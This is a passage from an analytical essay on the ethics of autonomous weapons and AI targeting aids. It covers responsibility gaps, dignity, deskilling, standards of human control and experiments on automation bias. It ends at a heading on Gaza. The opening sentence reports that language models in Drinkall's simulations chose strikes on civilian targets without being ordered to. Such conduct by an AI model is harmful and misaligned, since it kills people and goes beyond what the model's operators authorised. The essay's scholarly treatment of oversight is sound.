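Sparrow did not think the argument applied to the cruise missiles and torpedoes of 2007, which were still comparable to artillery that might land off target. The machine in the example was speculative then, but it is easier to imagine now because language models in Drinkall's simulations have chosen strikes on civilian targets without anyone ordering them to.

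Sparrow compares the machine to a child soldier, who is too independent for a commander to control fully but too immature to deserve punishment. Simpson and Müller (2015), in *Just War and Robots' Killings*, use the same comparison against the argument. Joseph Kony's Lord's Resistance Army abducted children in Uganda and neighbouring countries and made them fight, and nobody doubts that Kony is responsible for the killings they carried out. Giving a weapon to someone not competent to use it is negligent, like giving a learner driver the car keys and staying at home. A commander who deploys an unreliable robot is negligent in the same way.

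This is a convincing reply to the third premise, because people who cannot predict a particular act can still be held responsible for taking the risk. In *Autonomous weapons and distributed responsibility*, Schulzke argues that the military chain of command can determine who is responsible. A senior officer could even accept responsibility in advance for whatever the weapon does, so punishment would no longer be an unfair surprise.

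Simpson and Müller do find a different gap, which they explain with a bridge. Engineers build a bridge to a required standard of reliability, called its tolerance level. If someone drives a seven-ton lorry across a bridge marked for five tons and it collapses, the driver is to blame. If it collapses because the builders put too much sand in the concrete, the builders are to blame. But if a flood of a kind expected once in 300 years destroys a properly built bridge, nobody may be to blame, because the money needed to make it stronger could do more good elsewhere. Similarly, if a regulator rightly licenses a robot that attacks one non-combatant for every 100 combatants, and everyone follows the rules, nobody is to blame for that non-combatant's death.

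A regulator could license such a robot only if non-combatants on the other side faced less risk from a force with robots than from an all-human one, and if that risk were as low as the technology allows. Simpson and Müller adapt an example in which 20 million people each face a small risk of dying, rather than simply adding up the deaths.

| Policy | Risk to each person | Expected deaths |
|---|---|---|
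| Do nothing | 1 in 500,000 for everyone | 40 |
| Equal reduction | 1 in 1 million for everyone | 20 |
| Risk shifted to a minority | 1 in 19 million for 19 million people, 1 in 100,000 for 1 million | 11 |
| Unequal reduction | None for 10 million people, 1 in 1 million for the other 10 million | 10 |

The third policy saves more lives than the second, but it makes a million people five times as likely to die. Simpson and Müller think that is wrong, since those people would have good reason to reject it. They accept the fourth policy when a more equal one is unavailable, because it makes nobody worse off. Sending robots could likewise spare one side's soldiers and reduce the danger to the other side's civilians. An engineer would express their view as a separate constraint on each person's risk.

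The reply works only if someone can measure both risks. Simpson and Müller call the question of which would be lower deep and difficult, and an army that never compares predicted deaths with actual ones cannot answer it. Their scheme also makes the regulator responsible for allowing one wrongful death in every hundred or so, but leaves nobody responsible for the particular death.

Institutions can also create a responsibility gap where none exists in principle. In 2018 an Uber test car in self-driving mode killed Elaine Herzberg as she crossed a road in Arizona. Its designers had not allowed for pedestrians crossing outside a marked crossing, and had built in a delay before braking. Only the safety driver, who was not watching the road, faced criminal charges.

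Sparrow thinks a version of the problem also arises with decision-support systems. A fighter pilot may attack an aircraft because a program has marked it as hostile, with no time to check. The pilot formally made the decision, but based it mainly on the program's output. Better performance would make such deaths rarer and, if Simpson and Müller are right, could justify accepting the remaining risk. But it would not make anyone answerable for the deaths that still occurred.

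### Killing for the right reasons

Purves, Jenkins and Strawser made a different objection in 2015. As Robillard summarises it in *No Such Thing as Killer Robots* (2017), they argue that nobody can reduce moral reasoning to a code, and that a machine cannot act for the right reasons.

The first part is about performance. If no list of rules can fully express good judgement, a machine that follows a list will sometimes judge badly. This is a serious problem for Arkin's governor but a smaller one for current models, which also learn from examples. Tests can measure how often these models agree with good officers, at least where good officers agree with each other.

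The second part would apply even to a machine that never made a mistake. A person who takes a life should do so for the reason that justifies it, such as the threat the victim poses. A machine has no reasons of its own, so it should not take a life even when a soldier could rightly do so. If two soldiers each shoot a gunman attacking a convoy, one to protect the convoy and the other out of hatred for the gunman's people, both act lawfully, but most people would think worse of the second soldier.

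Robillard replies that this objection, like Sparrow's, relies on an incoherent idea of a machine that makes real decisions but is not responsible for them. If the machine does not really decide, the decision belongs to the people who built and deployed it, and they may have excellent reasons for it. The example of the two soldiers also shows that the objection has limits, because hardly anyone would want the hateful soldier to hold fire if only he were close enough to save the convoy.

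The people who deploy the machine do have reasons for attacking, but those reasons may not apply to the person it kills. They might have good grounds for attacking armed men near a base and know nothing about the shepherd with a rifle whom the machine finds there a week later. Artillery crews can also kill people they know nothing about, so the machine differs from artillery in degree. When a system only supports a human decision, the person deciding can have reasons specific to the target. But if an analyst's only reason is that the system gave someone a high score, the same objection applies.

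### Human dignity

Peter Asaro, a philosopher, and Christof Heyns, a human rights lawyer, object on grounds of human dignity, the worth that people have simply as people. Dignity rules out treating anyone as a mere object, and a machine that selects people to kill sorts them as it would sort objects. Its targets have, in Heyns's words, "no avenue, futile or not, of appealing to the humanity of the enemy". On this view, the machine violates their dignity however accurate it is.

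Renic and Schwarz argue that dignity depends on how a target is chosen, and that people should not be at the mercy of a system that cannot properly weigh whether they are liable to attack. This is their answer to the objection that a soldier under artillery fire cannot appeal to anyone's humanity either, and that a missile does the same damage whether a person or a program chose the target.

In *Ethical challenges in AI-enhanced military operations* (2023), a collection edited by Lucas, Syse and colleagues, the philosopher Leonard Kahn accepts much of the intuition but does not support the ban. Using a robot instead of workers to clear disease-carrying vermin from a derelict university building seems harmless or even preferable, but sending a robot to kill people seems to express contempt for them, even if it never picks the wrong person. Kahn thinks, however, that contempt for combatants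 is probably a less serious wrong than failing to protect civilians.

Kahn considers three cases in which an officer fighting a just war needs to capture a position. In the first, the only available soldiers would probably fail to distinguish civilians from combatants, while an advanced autonomous weapon would distinguish them very accurately. Kahn thinks the officer may use the weapon. In the second, capturing the position would also prevent large-scale assaults on civilians, and Kahn thinks the officer must use the weapon. In the third, a disciplined company could do the job properly, but the weapon would be more accurate still. Kahn thinks the officer must use the weapon here too, so on this view respect for civilians' dignity can require delegation.

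The cases show that dignity does not support an absolute ban, provided that such weapons can exist. But Kahn's standard for respecting basic dignity is too weak and needs a separate condition of proportionality. An attack meets the standard if it is militarily necessary, distinguishes combatants from non-combatants, does not target non-combatants and minimises incidental harm to them. An attack on one courier could satisfy all four conditions and still kill 40 neighbours if there were no less harmful way to carry out the attack.

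Richard Dean, in the same collection, considers what respect developers owe to public attitudes, which are often very sceptical of these weapons. Those attitudes matter if disrespect depends partly on convention, as Simpson and Müller believe. They expect people to get used to killer robots, as shoppers got used to self-checkout machines and soldiers to artillery. If so, public revulsion is a reason for caution now but might not be one in 50 years.

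Heyns thinks greater accuracy would not remove the wrong of delegating these choices, while Kahn thinks it could outweigh that wrong. Either way, the objection is strongest against systems that pick out individual people from data, and much weaker against a missile that homes in on a warship. It also applies to decision-support systems when the person who approves the attack sees only a score.

### Systematic killing

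People can also get used to things they should have resisted. Renic and Schwarz fear that autonomous weapons will make killing a matter of routine. They argue from history:

1. When organisations kill by sorting people into categories and processing them, they tend to value those people less, and their own members tend to stop judging what they are doing.
2. Autonomous weapons necessarily kill in this way.
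3. Their use is therefore likely to weaken restraint in war.

In the Second Boer War, British forces under Herbert Kitchener measured success by a weekly "bag" of enemies killed, captured and wounded. In Vietnam, US defense secretary Robert McNamara, a former Ford executive, relied on counts of enemy dead. This encouraged troops to kill as many suspected enemies as possible, and loose black clothing could be enough to make someone a suspect. An intelligence source said that analysts in the later American drone campaign called the person they were tracking a "selector" instead of using a name. President Obama said that the machinery of the drone programme had become too easy to use. Renic and Schwarz also discuss the Nazi camps, though they say that autonomous weapons are not morally close to genocide.

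To explain how ordinary people take part in such killing, Renic and Schwarz use three processes that the psychologist Herbert Kelman described in 1973. Authorisation lets people leave the moral question to someone with authority. Routinisation breaks the work into steps, so that each person concentrates on doing their own step well. Dehumanisation makes the victims seem less than human. Renic and Schwarz argue that with an autonomous weapon, the apparently superior machine becomes the authority, engineers and operators each handle a small part of the process, and the target becomes a pattern in data.

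This history justifies a warning, but it doesn't show that autonomous weapons will make armies less restrained. Renic and Schwarz chose campaigns in which systematic killing went badly wrong, without comparing them with campaigns in which systematic procedures saved lives. A no-strike list, for example, also sorts places into categories and makes decisions routine. Renic and Schwarz accept that the laws of war are systematic too, and criticise "intensified systematization", in which calculation, classification and optimisation come to dominate the killing. It may be hard to tell beforehand whether a new system will lead to this.

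The body counts in Vietnam were also a bad objective function. An army that rewards units for high body counts will get them, but it could reward something else. Arkin could add that soldiers committed all the historical crimes on the list and that machines do not grow callous. But the people who set a machine's thresholds can grow callous, possibly without ever seeing a victim.

The objection is most persuasive when the ROE permit an attack without requiring it, because a person can then choose to hold back. A soldier who finds an enemy clerk washing in a river may let him live, whereas a weapon built to attack every lawful target would kill him. Neither would break the law, so a comparison that counted only violations would miss the difference. A designer could program some restraint, but only for situations that someone had anticipated.

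All this applies at least as much to decision-support systems, because Kelman's processes affect people and these systems keep more people involved. Greater accuracy would reduce mistaken killings, but it would not restore the occasions for mercy, and it might encourage a force to strike more often.

### Losing moral skill

Delegation may also affect the officers who remain in charge, because they learn to judge by making difficult decisions and answering for them. If software makes or prepares most of those decisions, officers get less practice, so their judgement is likely to get worse and they may not be able to correct the software when it fails. An officer who used to assess 200 targets a year might assess only the ten that the software marks as doubtful. Those would be the hardest cases, and the officer would have little recent practice on easier ones.

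Sigurd Hovd, also writing in Lucas and colleagues, argues that military virtues depend on professional roles and institutions, and that these are therefore the most likely source of this "ethical deskilling". If that is right, the effect of the software depends on how an army uses it. For example, officers could record their own judgement before seeing the software's output, or practise on past cases. An army could find out how serious the problem is by testing officers' judgement before they start using targeting software and again a few years later.

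Some philosophers see these difficult decisions as a burden that machines should take over. Elke Schwarz discusses their arguments in *Engineering Moral Failure?*, a chapter in *The Realities of Autonomous Weapons*, edited by Bächle and Bareis (2025). Cappuccio and two colleagues argue that only beings with a conscience can be traumatised by killing, that reducing such trauma is a moral duty, and that armies should therefore replace soldiers with autonomous weapons. Duncan MacIntosh likewise wants to spread the "cost of conscience" by letting a machine choose exactly whom to kill and when.

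An officer who feels nothing about a decision to kill has lost one reason to question it, though trauma is a serious harm and nobody should have to suffer it just to stay in practice. Better software would make the loss of skill worse, since reliable systems give people fewer errors to catch and less reason to look for them. This applies to both kinds of system, but the loss may be harder to notice with decision support, because a person still signs every approval.

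### When ethics becomes an engineering problem

Schwarz, a political theorist and co-author of *Crimes of Dispassion*, points out that the argument about trauma is about reducing the harm that killing does to the killer, and almost entirely leaves out the person killed. Schwarz finds the same imbalance in work by Erich Riesen, who argues that commanders should spare their soldiers physical, psychological and moral risk, provided this does not violate justice or make the world worse. Riesen sets out this duty to soldiers in detail, but Schwarz objects that he leaves the conditions that might protect everyone else vague.

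Schwarz's wider claim is that treating ethics as a problem to be solved changes what people count as ethical. The argument can be reconstructed in four steps:

1. To solve a moral problem by calculation, someone has to turn it into variables and give them weights.
2. Accuracy, casualties and risks to one's own side are fairly easy to express in this way. What one owes to the person killed, or whether the war can still end in a decent peace, is not.
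3. Considerations that do not fit are left out or given a technical meaning.
4. People can then call a system ethical because it does well on the remaining variables, although they have stopped asking some of the questions that ethics requires.

The third step explains much of the official language about responsible military AI. Trust between people involves depending on someone who could hurt you, but engineers call a system trustworthy when it works as intended. Responsibility, which among people means answering to somebody, can become a function that a designer assigns to a post or component.

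For example, suppose the staff considering an attack on the headquarters in Tripoli asks for an ethical targeting system, and its developers deliver one that finds the least harmful attack with at least a 90 per cent chance of success. The staff will discuss whether two expected casualties are acceptable, and whether 85 per cent would be enough. They may never discuss whether to attack the headquarters at all, or what they would owe the families next door afterwards, because the system has no place to enter these questions, even though nobody decided they were unimportant.

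Schwarz traces this way of thinking to cybernetics, the study of control and communication in machines and living things. Its founder, Norbert Wiener, warned in 1954 that people would hand difficult decisions to machines without asking what principles the machines followed. The philosopher Hans Jonas later observed that people tend to describe human abilities in terms of the machines that replace them.

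In the 2025 essay *On the new demise of ethics*, Schwarz argues that parts of moral philosophy developed in the same direction. The main example is the trolley problem, in which a runaway tram will kill five people unless someone diverts it onto a track where it will kill one. Philosophers have produced many versions, each changing a detail to see whether the killing still seems justified. Schwarz sees the same kind of reasoning in estimates of collateral damage, but acknowledges that Philippa Foot, who devised the problem, did not intend it to be used so formulaically.

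Schwarz would rather see ethics as a practice between people who depend on and can hurt each other, and who therefore have to justify what they do. The chapter in Bächle and Bareis draws on Beschorner and Krause, who identify three features of human decisions that a calculation lacks: people imagine possible futures, can decide something unexpected, and expect others to judge them. A machine in the process makes it harder to see who is responsible, which Rubel, Castro and Pham call "agency laundering". For instance, a commander might say that the system chose the house.

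Schwarz's worry is different from Sparrow's. Following the philosopher Alasdair MacIntyre, Schwarz holds that people in large organisations remain responsible even when their roles keep them from seeing the consequences of their work, because they helped to create that limitation. They are still to blame, but they may no longer understand why.

One reply is that law and ROE already simplify moral questions. Soldiers may lawfully kill a conscripted enemy infantryman who never wanted to fight, although some philosophers think a soldier's liability to attack should depend on whether his cause is just. American casualty estimates treat a school as floor space and occupants. If simplifying is a fault, the law of war has it too, but the law has good reason to simplify. Renic and Schwarz themselves say that people value international humanitarian law because human judgement has so often failed to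 restrain soldiers.

Schwarz answers that neither the law nor the principles of just war were meant to be a checklist, and that people must keep examining the rules they follow. This is true of some rules, such as those on "excessive" harm and "feasible" precautions, which require a fresh judgement each time. Other rules work best as a checklist. A tired crew should not have to consider whether a functioning hospital might be worth bombing, and little is lost by programming that prohibition. The critique applies most clearly when a program replaces an open term with a fixed number and its users forget that somebody chose the number.

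Numbers can also help people deliberate. A staff that refused to compare 250 casualties with 12 would have failed the people living near the headquarters. Schwarz objects to thinking "in mere numerical terms", an objection that leaves room for numbers in the discussion.

A government can spend months debating a rule that a machine then applies in a second, so the essay's claim that AI's emphasis on speed is "utterly incompatible with ethical deliberation" is too strong. But if a case arises that the debate did not cover, nobody can reconsider the rule before the machine applies it.

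Better performance would not answer Schwarz's critique, because people measure performance using variables they have already chosen, and they cannot tell from a higher score what they left out. The critique applies to decision-support systems as much as to autonomous weapons. It also applies to a staff officer with a paper worksheet, who can just as easily mistake a low casualty estimate for a good reason to attack.

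## Does a person who approves a strike exercise judgement?

Governments often answer objections to delegated killing by pointing to the person who approves each strike. That is a good answer only if the approval depends on what the target is. If an officer would have approved a family's house as readily as a headquarters, the software has in effect chosen the target.

### What the standards require

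The American standard is the "appropriate levels of human judgment" in Directive 3000.09. The Department of Defense places much of the duty to meet this standard on designers. Trained operators must be able to understand the controls, see the weapon's status and switch its functions on and off. The weapon must complete its attacks within the time and area that the commander intended. If it cannot, it must stop or ask the operator before continuing.

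The directive does not define "appropriate", and Human Rights Watch criticised the 2023 revision for keeping ambiguities from the 2012 version. Some vagueness is reasonable, because a ship's gun that shoots down missiles needs less supervision than a drone searching a town for fighters. A bigger gap is that the directive does not seem to cover decision-support systems, although the department's general AI principles require personnel to use "appropriate levels of judgment and care" and to remain responsible. The phrase may soon become law, since a Senate committee put it in a draft defence bill in June 2026, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*.

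Many states and campaigners prefer the term "meaningful human control". In *Autonomous weapons systems, Artificial Intelligence and the problem of meaningful human control*, Schwarz lists its usual elements, including a trained operator who knows enough about the target, the weapon and the setting to make a conscious decision, a tested and predictable weapon, and time to intervene. The ICRC adds that the intention of the person who activates the weapon must be closely connected to the consequences of the specific attack, so it is not enough that people built the weapon and switched it on. In its *Statement on Box V* (2026), the campaign group Stop Killer Robots argues that nobody can be meaningfully responsible for a weapon without meaningful control over it.

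The UN expert group on lethal autonomous weapons used different words in its *Rolling Text* (2025), a December draft that called for "context-appropriate human judgement and control". According to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report*, the chair moved this phrase from the part on existing law to the part on obligations specific to autonomous weapons. States adopted the group's final report by consensus on 4 September 2026. The chair, Robert in den Bosch, summarised it at a preparatory meeting for the UN's *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. By his account, the report requires control and human judgement to ensure compliance with the law, and requires that people be able to understand the weapons' anticipated effects.

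The agreement leaves a lot open. Russia told the same meeting that states should decide for themselves what form control takes, and Austria complained that late changes had removed important paragraphs. JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) reported that the review conference in November ended without a mandate to negotiate a treaty.

| Standard | What a person must know | What they must be able to do | What they must answer for |
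|---|---|---|---|
| Appropriate levels of human judgment (United States) | How to operate the weapon and what it is doing | Switch functions on and off, and keep attacks within the intended time and area | Using the weapon with care and within the law and the ROE |
| Meaningful human control (ICRC and many states) | The target, the weapon and the setting, well enough to foresee the effects | Supervise the weapon, and intervene or deactivate it in time | The consequences of the specific attack |
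| Control and human judgement (UN expert group) | The weapon's anticipated effects in different circumstances | Exercise enough control to comply with the law | The weapon's use, under measures on responsibility and accountability |

The standards give different results when a commander releases a drone to search for and attack targets over a town for a week. If the drone stays over the town and finishes within the week, as the commander intended, it meets the American requirement on time and area, although a reviewer could still find the level of judgement inappropriate. It would almost certainly fail the ICRC's test, because nobody could connect the commander's intention on Monday with a particular death on Saturday.

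### Judging a strike and judging its limits

A commander can exercise judgement without seeing every target. Suppose a drone can attack rocket launchers in a valley. The commander could watch its video and approve each attack, or study the valley in the morning and then let the drone attack launchers there for half an hour without further approval. The second option would still be a judgement about whom to attack, provided the commander had good grounds to expect that any attack within those limits would be lawful.

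How good those grounds are depends heavily on the limits. Suppose that civilian lorries which the drone might mistake for launchers enter the valley at random, on average one every five hours. The probability that at least one enters within $t$ hours is

$$1-e^{-t/5}$$

This gives about 10 per cent for half an hour and 99 per cent for a full day. A commander might be able to defend the half-hour mission, especially if the drone rarely mistakes a lorry for a launcher. A full-day mission with the same drone over the same valley would rely almost entirely on the drone's ability to tell the two apart.

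Unlike a limit on target type, a limit on time or area doesn't depend on image recognition. If the recognition fails, the drone will still stop after half an hour and stay inside the valley, as long as its clock and navigation work. A rule that it may attack only launchers gives no protection in that case, because the drone uses image recognition to apply the rule. A commander who relies on a target-type limit therefore needs to know how often the software makes mistakes in places like this valley. The ICRC wants limits on tasks, target types, surroundings, duration and area, as well as supervision. It notes that most autonomous weapons so far have attacked objects such as incoming missiles in tightly constrained settings.

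The philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven proposed an account of meaningful human control in 2018 that applies to both ways of judging. It has two conditions:

- **Tracking.** The whole system, including its human operators, must respond to the relevant human reasons for and against acting and to the facts that bear on them. If those reasons changed, its behaviour would change too.
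- **Tracing.** It must be possible to trace the system's actions to at least one person, among those who designed or used it, who understands what it can do and knows that others may rightly hold them responsible for its effects.

If a launcher's crew climb out with their hands up and the drone cannot recognise surrender, the tracking condition fails, however carefully the commander drew the boundaries. But having a person approve each strike does not guarantee control either. Suppose an officer approves 300 names a day from a ranked list. The officer is on record as approving each one, but the tracing condition fails if no one involved, including the officer, understands how the software ranks the names. The tracking condition fails if the officer would have approved any name on the list.

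Both conditions can be met to different degrees, and Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven do not give regulators a threshold for either. Tracking does, however, suggest a practical test. Researchers can change the facts, or the machine's advice about them, and see which of the two people decides differently as a result.

### What people do with a machine's advice

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's recommendation without enough independent checking. Algorithm aversion is the opposite mistake of rejecting a machine's advice despite good evidence that it is reliable.

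In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) looked for both in 9,000 adults from nine countries, including the United States, Russia and China. Participants learned to tell their own side's aircraft from the enemy's by the shape of the wings and tail. After five practice rounds with feedback, they identified ten partly hidden aircraft, with 7 or 10 seconds for each. In most rounds they then received advice, which was right or wrong at random, and could change their answer. The researchers described the adviser as either an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and as either thoroughly tested or still in testing.

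People with the least knowledge and experience of AI had an estimated 20 per cent chance of changing their answer after receiving AI advice. The figure rose to 25 per cent for people with a moderate background, then fell to 16 per cent for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn think a little knowledge makes people overconfident about what AI can do. These figures include changes from a wrong answer to a right one, so they measure how much the advice influenced people rather than how often it misled them. When the researchers described the adviser as thoroughly tested, participants changed their answers more often on the human analyst's advice than on the AI's.

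In May 2025, 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, did the same task for *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026). The study compared the cadets with 702 people from the earlier survey who were aged 25 or under and had attended university. It measured errors only in the easier rounds, where participants could check the aircraft against a guide, and only when the AI contradicted a participant's first answer.

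| | Cadets | Comparable civilians |
|---|---|---|
| Average score in practice rounds | 77% | 52% |
| Followed wrong advice, as a share of all these cases | 3.9% | 9.0% |
| Rejected right advice, as a share of all these cases | 44.4% | 45.1% |
| Estimated chance of following AI advice when it was wrong | 8.3% | 18.2% |

The cadets were less than half as likely to follow wrong advice. They also changed their answers nearly twice as often for a thoroughly tested adviser as for one still in testing, while the comparable civilians made almost no distinction. An army would want its officers to respond to evidence of reliability this way.

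The civilians' practice score of 52 per cent, however, was barely better than guessing between two answers, and someone who is guessing has good reason to take advice. The gap between the groups remained when the researchers adjusted for practice scores, but they could not show that military training caused it. They had also surveyed the civilians three years before the other group, when fewer people had used AI tools.

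Both groups rejected correct advice much more often than they followed wrong advice. Rejecting correct advice can also lead to deaths. In 1988 the American cruiser USS *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner, killing all 290 people on board. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew rejected that identification.

People deferred far more when they could not check the answer. In *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (2024), Holbrook, Holman and colleagues describe a simulated drone mission. Participants saw eight images in succession, each for 0.65 seconds and each with a symbol marking the people in it as enemies or civilians. One image then reappeared without its symbol. Participants tried to recall whether it had been marked enemy or civilian, heard a robot's opinion, answered again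 and decided whether to fire a missile. The robot told them it could make mistakes, but not that it would agree or disagree with them at random.

| | First experiment (135 people) | Second experiment (423 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy before the robot's opinion | 72.1% | 65.0% |
| Changed their identification when the robot disagreed | 58.3% | 67.3% |
| Accuracy after the robot disagreed | 53.8% | 41.3% |

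When the robot agreed, participants who kept their answer became about 16 points more confident on a 100-point scale, although its agreement contained no information. An officer may likewise feel surer of a first impression when a machine happens to confirm it, even if the officer has learned nothing new.

Changing an answer can still be the right response. Suppose an analyst is right 72 per cent of the time and a machine 90 per cent of the time, and their errors are independent. When they disagree, the probability that the analyst is right is

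$$\frac{0.72 \times 0.10}{0.72 \times 0.10 + 0.28 \times 0.90} \approx 0.22$$

The analyst should therefore switch. If the machine is only guessing, the probability stays at 0.72 and the analyst should not switch. Holbrook and colleagues' participants had no feedback to show whether the robot was guessing, and those in the second experiment assumed it was better at the task than they were. Their mistake was to trust it without evidence of its accuracy.

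These experiments are about identifying a target, which is a question of fact. *Robots in the moral loop* (Tossell, Kuennen and colleagues, 2025) tested advice on a moral question. For three months, 62 American military cadets worked in a simulated command centre, 41 with a robot adviser and 21 with a human one. They then chose among five ways of dividing deaths between soldiers and civilians in a war. Sacrificing all the soldiers meant 6 million deaths in total, and sacrificing all the civilians meant 4 million.

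After the adviser recommended minimising total deaths, 30 of the 62 cadets changed their answer. The share was almost the same for the robot (20 of 41) and the human adviser (10 of 21). When the adviser then recommended minimising civilian deaths, 28 of those 30 changed again. Every cadet received advice, so the experiment cannot show how many would have changed just because someone asked them again. A choice between millions of deaths is also very different from approving one strike. But if robots do influence moral judgement about as much as people do, they are a greater concern, because the same program could push every staff that uses it in the same direction, while a human adviser influences only one.

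Studies of civilian volunteers can show that people sometimes defer to advice that deserves no trust, and which conditions make this more common, but not how often it happens in a real targeting staff. Officers have training, colleagues, a lawyer and usually more than ten seconds to decide, and Holbrook and colleagues state that their task bears no resemblance to real military procedures.

Real conditions could also make deference worse. The volunteers made ten or twelve decisions rather than working a long shift, and no commander was waiting for more targets. The advice they received was also often wrong. In a review cited by Kahn and colleagues, people made more errors of this kind when automation was consistently accurate than when its accuracy varied. People might therefore check a very reliable targeting system least carefully. The cadets resemble the eventual users more closely, but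 they were students with no responsibility for a real attack. None of these experiments tested whether people notice something the software did not point out, such as a family that moved into a building the night before.

### How much time is there to decide?

The number of targets, staff and hours determines the average time for each decision. If $N$ people each spend $H$ hours a day reviewing targets, and $r$ of them must review each of the day's $T$ targets, the average number of minutes for each review is

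$$\frac{60NH}{rT}$$

According to Kahn and colleagues, a US Army corps using Maven needed only 20 people to match the performance of a targeting cell that had more than 2,000 during the invasion of Iraq. Suppose 20 people do nothing but review targets for ten hours a day. The table includes Katrina Manson's figures for Maven's daily capacity, 1,000 and 5,000 targets, although a force need not approve every target its software can process.

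| Targets a day | Time per review, one reviewer each | Time per review, two reviewers each |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2 hours | 1 hour |
| 1,000 | 12 minutes | 6 minutes |
| 5,000 | 2 minutes 24 seconds | 1 minute 12 seconds |

If two people each spent half an hour on every target, 1,000 targets a day would take 100 reviewers and 5,000 would take 500, which is still only a quarter of the old cell's staff. Software that finds targets faster therefore does not require anyone to approve them in a minute. A force ends up with one-minute approvals if it uses the software to cut staff and carry out more strikes at the same time.

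Reviewers need not spend the same amount of time on every target. With 1,000 targets, 20 reviewers and one reviewer per target, they could spend one minute on each of 900 clear cases and have 111 minutes for each of the 100 doubtful ones. This works well if the software can tell which cases are doubtful. If it is wrong about 1 per cent of the cases it marks as clear, reviewers will spend one minute on each of nine misidentified targets a day.

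### Which remedies might work?

Extra time helps only if reviewers have something to check the software's summary against. An officer who spends 12 minutes looking at the summary alone may learn no more than in the first minute. The officer needs access to the original video or intercepts and the authority to ask for more.

Software could help an officer decide whether to trust it by showing how uncertain its output is. The cadets' response to the description of their adviser's testing suggests that trained users can use such information. But an 80 per cent confidence score is useful only if the software correctly identifies about 80 per cent of the targets with that score under conditions like the current ones. Explanations that are too simple or too demanding can increase misplaced trust, especially among people who know little about AI, according to research cited by Kahn and colleagues.

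Holbrook and colleagues suggest making people deliberate before they see the machine's advice, or showing the advice only on request. They cite an experiment in which such measures reduced overreliance on AI in planning healthy meals. In their own study, however, participants gave an answer before hearing from the robot, and most changed it when the robot disagreed. Recording a first impression is therefore not enough. An officer might resist bad advice better after writing down the evidence for that impression, such as "two men carried launch tubes into the building at 06.10", because the officer would then have to weigh the machine's disagreement against a specific observation. This still needs testing with real targeting staff.

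Requiring a reason before approval could also be a military disadvantage, because commanders who accept only advice they can justify will sometimes reject a brilliant plan. Simpson, in *AlphaGo's Move 37 and Its Implications for AI-Supported Military Decision-Making*, describes a famous move by a program that plays the board game Go. Experts thought the move was a mistake, and the program calculated a 1 in 10,000 chance that a human would play it, but the move helped to win the game. A commander may receive equally surprising advice and have to choose between trusting the machine and trusting their own judgement.

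That may be a serious loss when the advice is about where to move a brigade. The objection is much weaker when the advice is to kill someone, because officers who cannot explain why they believe a house is a headquarters have not met the legal duty to verify the target.

Multiple checks probably offer the most protection, but only if they are independent. Suppose 50 of 1,000 proposed targets are misidentified and each reviewer misses 20 per cent of such errors. One reviewer would let ten through. Two reviewers working independently would let two through. If the second reviewer can see the first one's approval and half the time accepts it without checking, six would get through. Even a large number of reviewers may miss the same errors if they all rely on the same misleading image.

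Human sources can fail together too. In *We Shot the Wrong People* (2026), Ramos describes leading a platoon of US Army Rangers in Afghanistan in 2009, twenty hours into a firefight. Radio intercepts, snipers and a machine-gun team all seemed to confirm that the enemy was closing in. Ramos authorised them to fire, but they fired on the wrong location and wounded two Rangers. Ramos immediately told the commander that he had made the decision himself and was responsible for it. The case shows that a person can exercise judgement, take responsibility for it and still be wrong. Ramos thinks a machine that compared the sources and flagged contradictions might have helped, but that a person should still decide.

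A force could also test whether its officers exercise judgement by secretly adding known false targets to their review list, with safeguards to ensure that nobody attacks them. Airports test baggage screeners similarly by inserting images of weapons into X-rays. If officers approved 60 out of 100 false targets, the force would know that its human check was failing. The test would apply the tracking condition directly by showing whether officers' decisions change when the facts do. It would also give officers practice at refusing strikes.

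Slower procedures are the simplest remedy, but the harm from delay depends on the target. An hour's delay matters little for a bridge that will still be there tomorrow, but may be disastrous for a missile launcher about to fire. A sensible rule would therefore set a minimum review time for planned strikes and require a specific reason to shorten it. Units cannot wait for official doctrine to settle these questions. An article in The Cove, an Australian Army publication, offers five draft procedures for units to develop because the formal process has not yet released any.

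### Can control be meaningful at machine speed?

Schwarz doubts that better interfaces and procedures can solve the problem. Schwarz argues that AI targeting systems shape how their users think, contrary to the usual assumption that a weapon is a neutral tool and that its user stays in charge. On this view, the systems limit moral judgement by restricting what users can take in, what they can know and how much time they have. The US Army's ATLAS programme for armoured vehicles, for example, aims to find, identify and engage targets three times faster than crews can by hand. It shows the crew a list of "objects of interest" to choose from. The crew can reject everything on the list, but they may never consider an object that is not on it.

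This is a convincing criticism of approving targets one by one at high speed. An officer with 72 seconds per review has to rely on the software's selection and summary, and the experiments suggest that people can be badly misled when they cannot check. The officer's approval then adds little protection, and it may do harm if it leads others to assume that someone has checked the target properly.

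The criticism is weaker when people set limits in advance. A ship's captain who switches on an automatic gun in the open sea to shoot at objects approaching at missile speed cannot judge each shot. But the captain can deliberate for an hour beforehand about which aircraft might be nearby, how the gun has performed in tests and when to switch it off. Requiring the captain to approve every shot would add no judgement, and the delay might allow a missile to sink the ship.

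Schwarz's point about knowledge still applies to limits set in advance. A commander who cannot predict what an image-recognition program will classify as a launcher does not understand the effect of a "launchers only" limit. Tight limits on time, area and the number of attacks can contain the damage, but they do not make a mistaken attack within them lawful.

Advance limits can therefore replace individual approval where the surroundings are simple and change slowly, as is often the case at sea or in the air. In a city, civilians move, fighters surrender and a building's use changes within hours. Limits tight enough to guarantee lawful attacks there would rule out almost every attack by an autonomous weapon. A force that wants human judgement in a city has to review each target individually, with enough people and time to find reasons to refuse. If it lacks the people or the time, it has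 to attack fewer targets.

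## How did the rules work in Gaza and Iran?

Israel's war in Gaza, which began in October 2023, and the American air campaign against Iran, which began in February 2026, both used decision-support systems to prepare attacks on thousands of targets. People formally approved those attacks. Neither government has published its ROE for the campaign, so outsiders have to rely on official statements, denials, and the accounts of anonymous officers and officials.

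### What the Gospel and Lavender did

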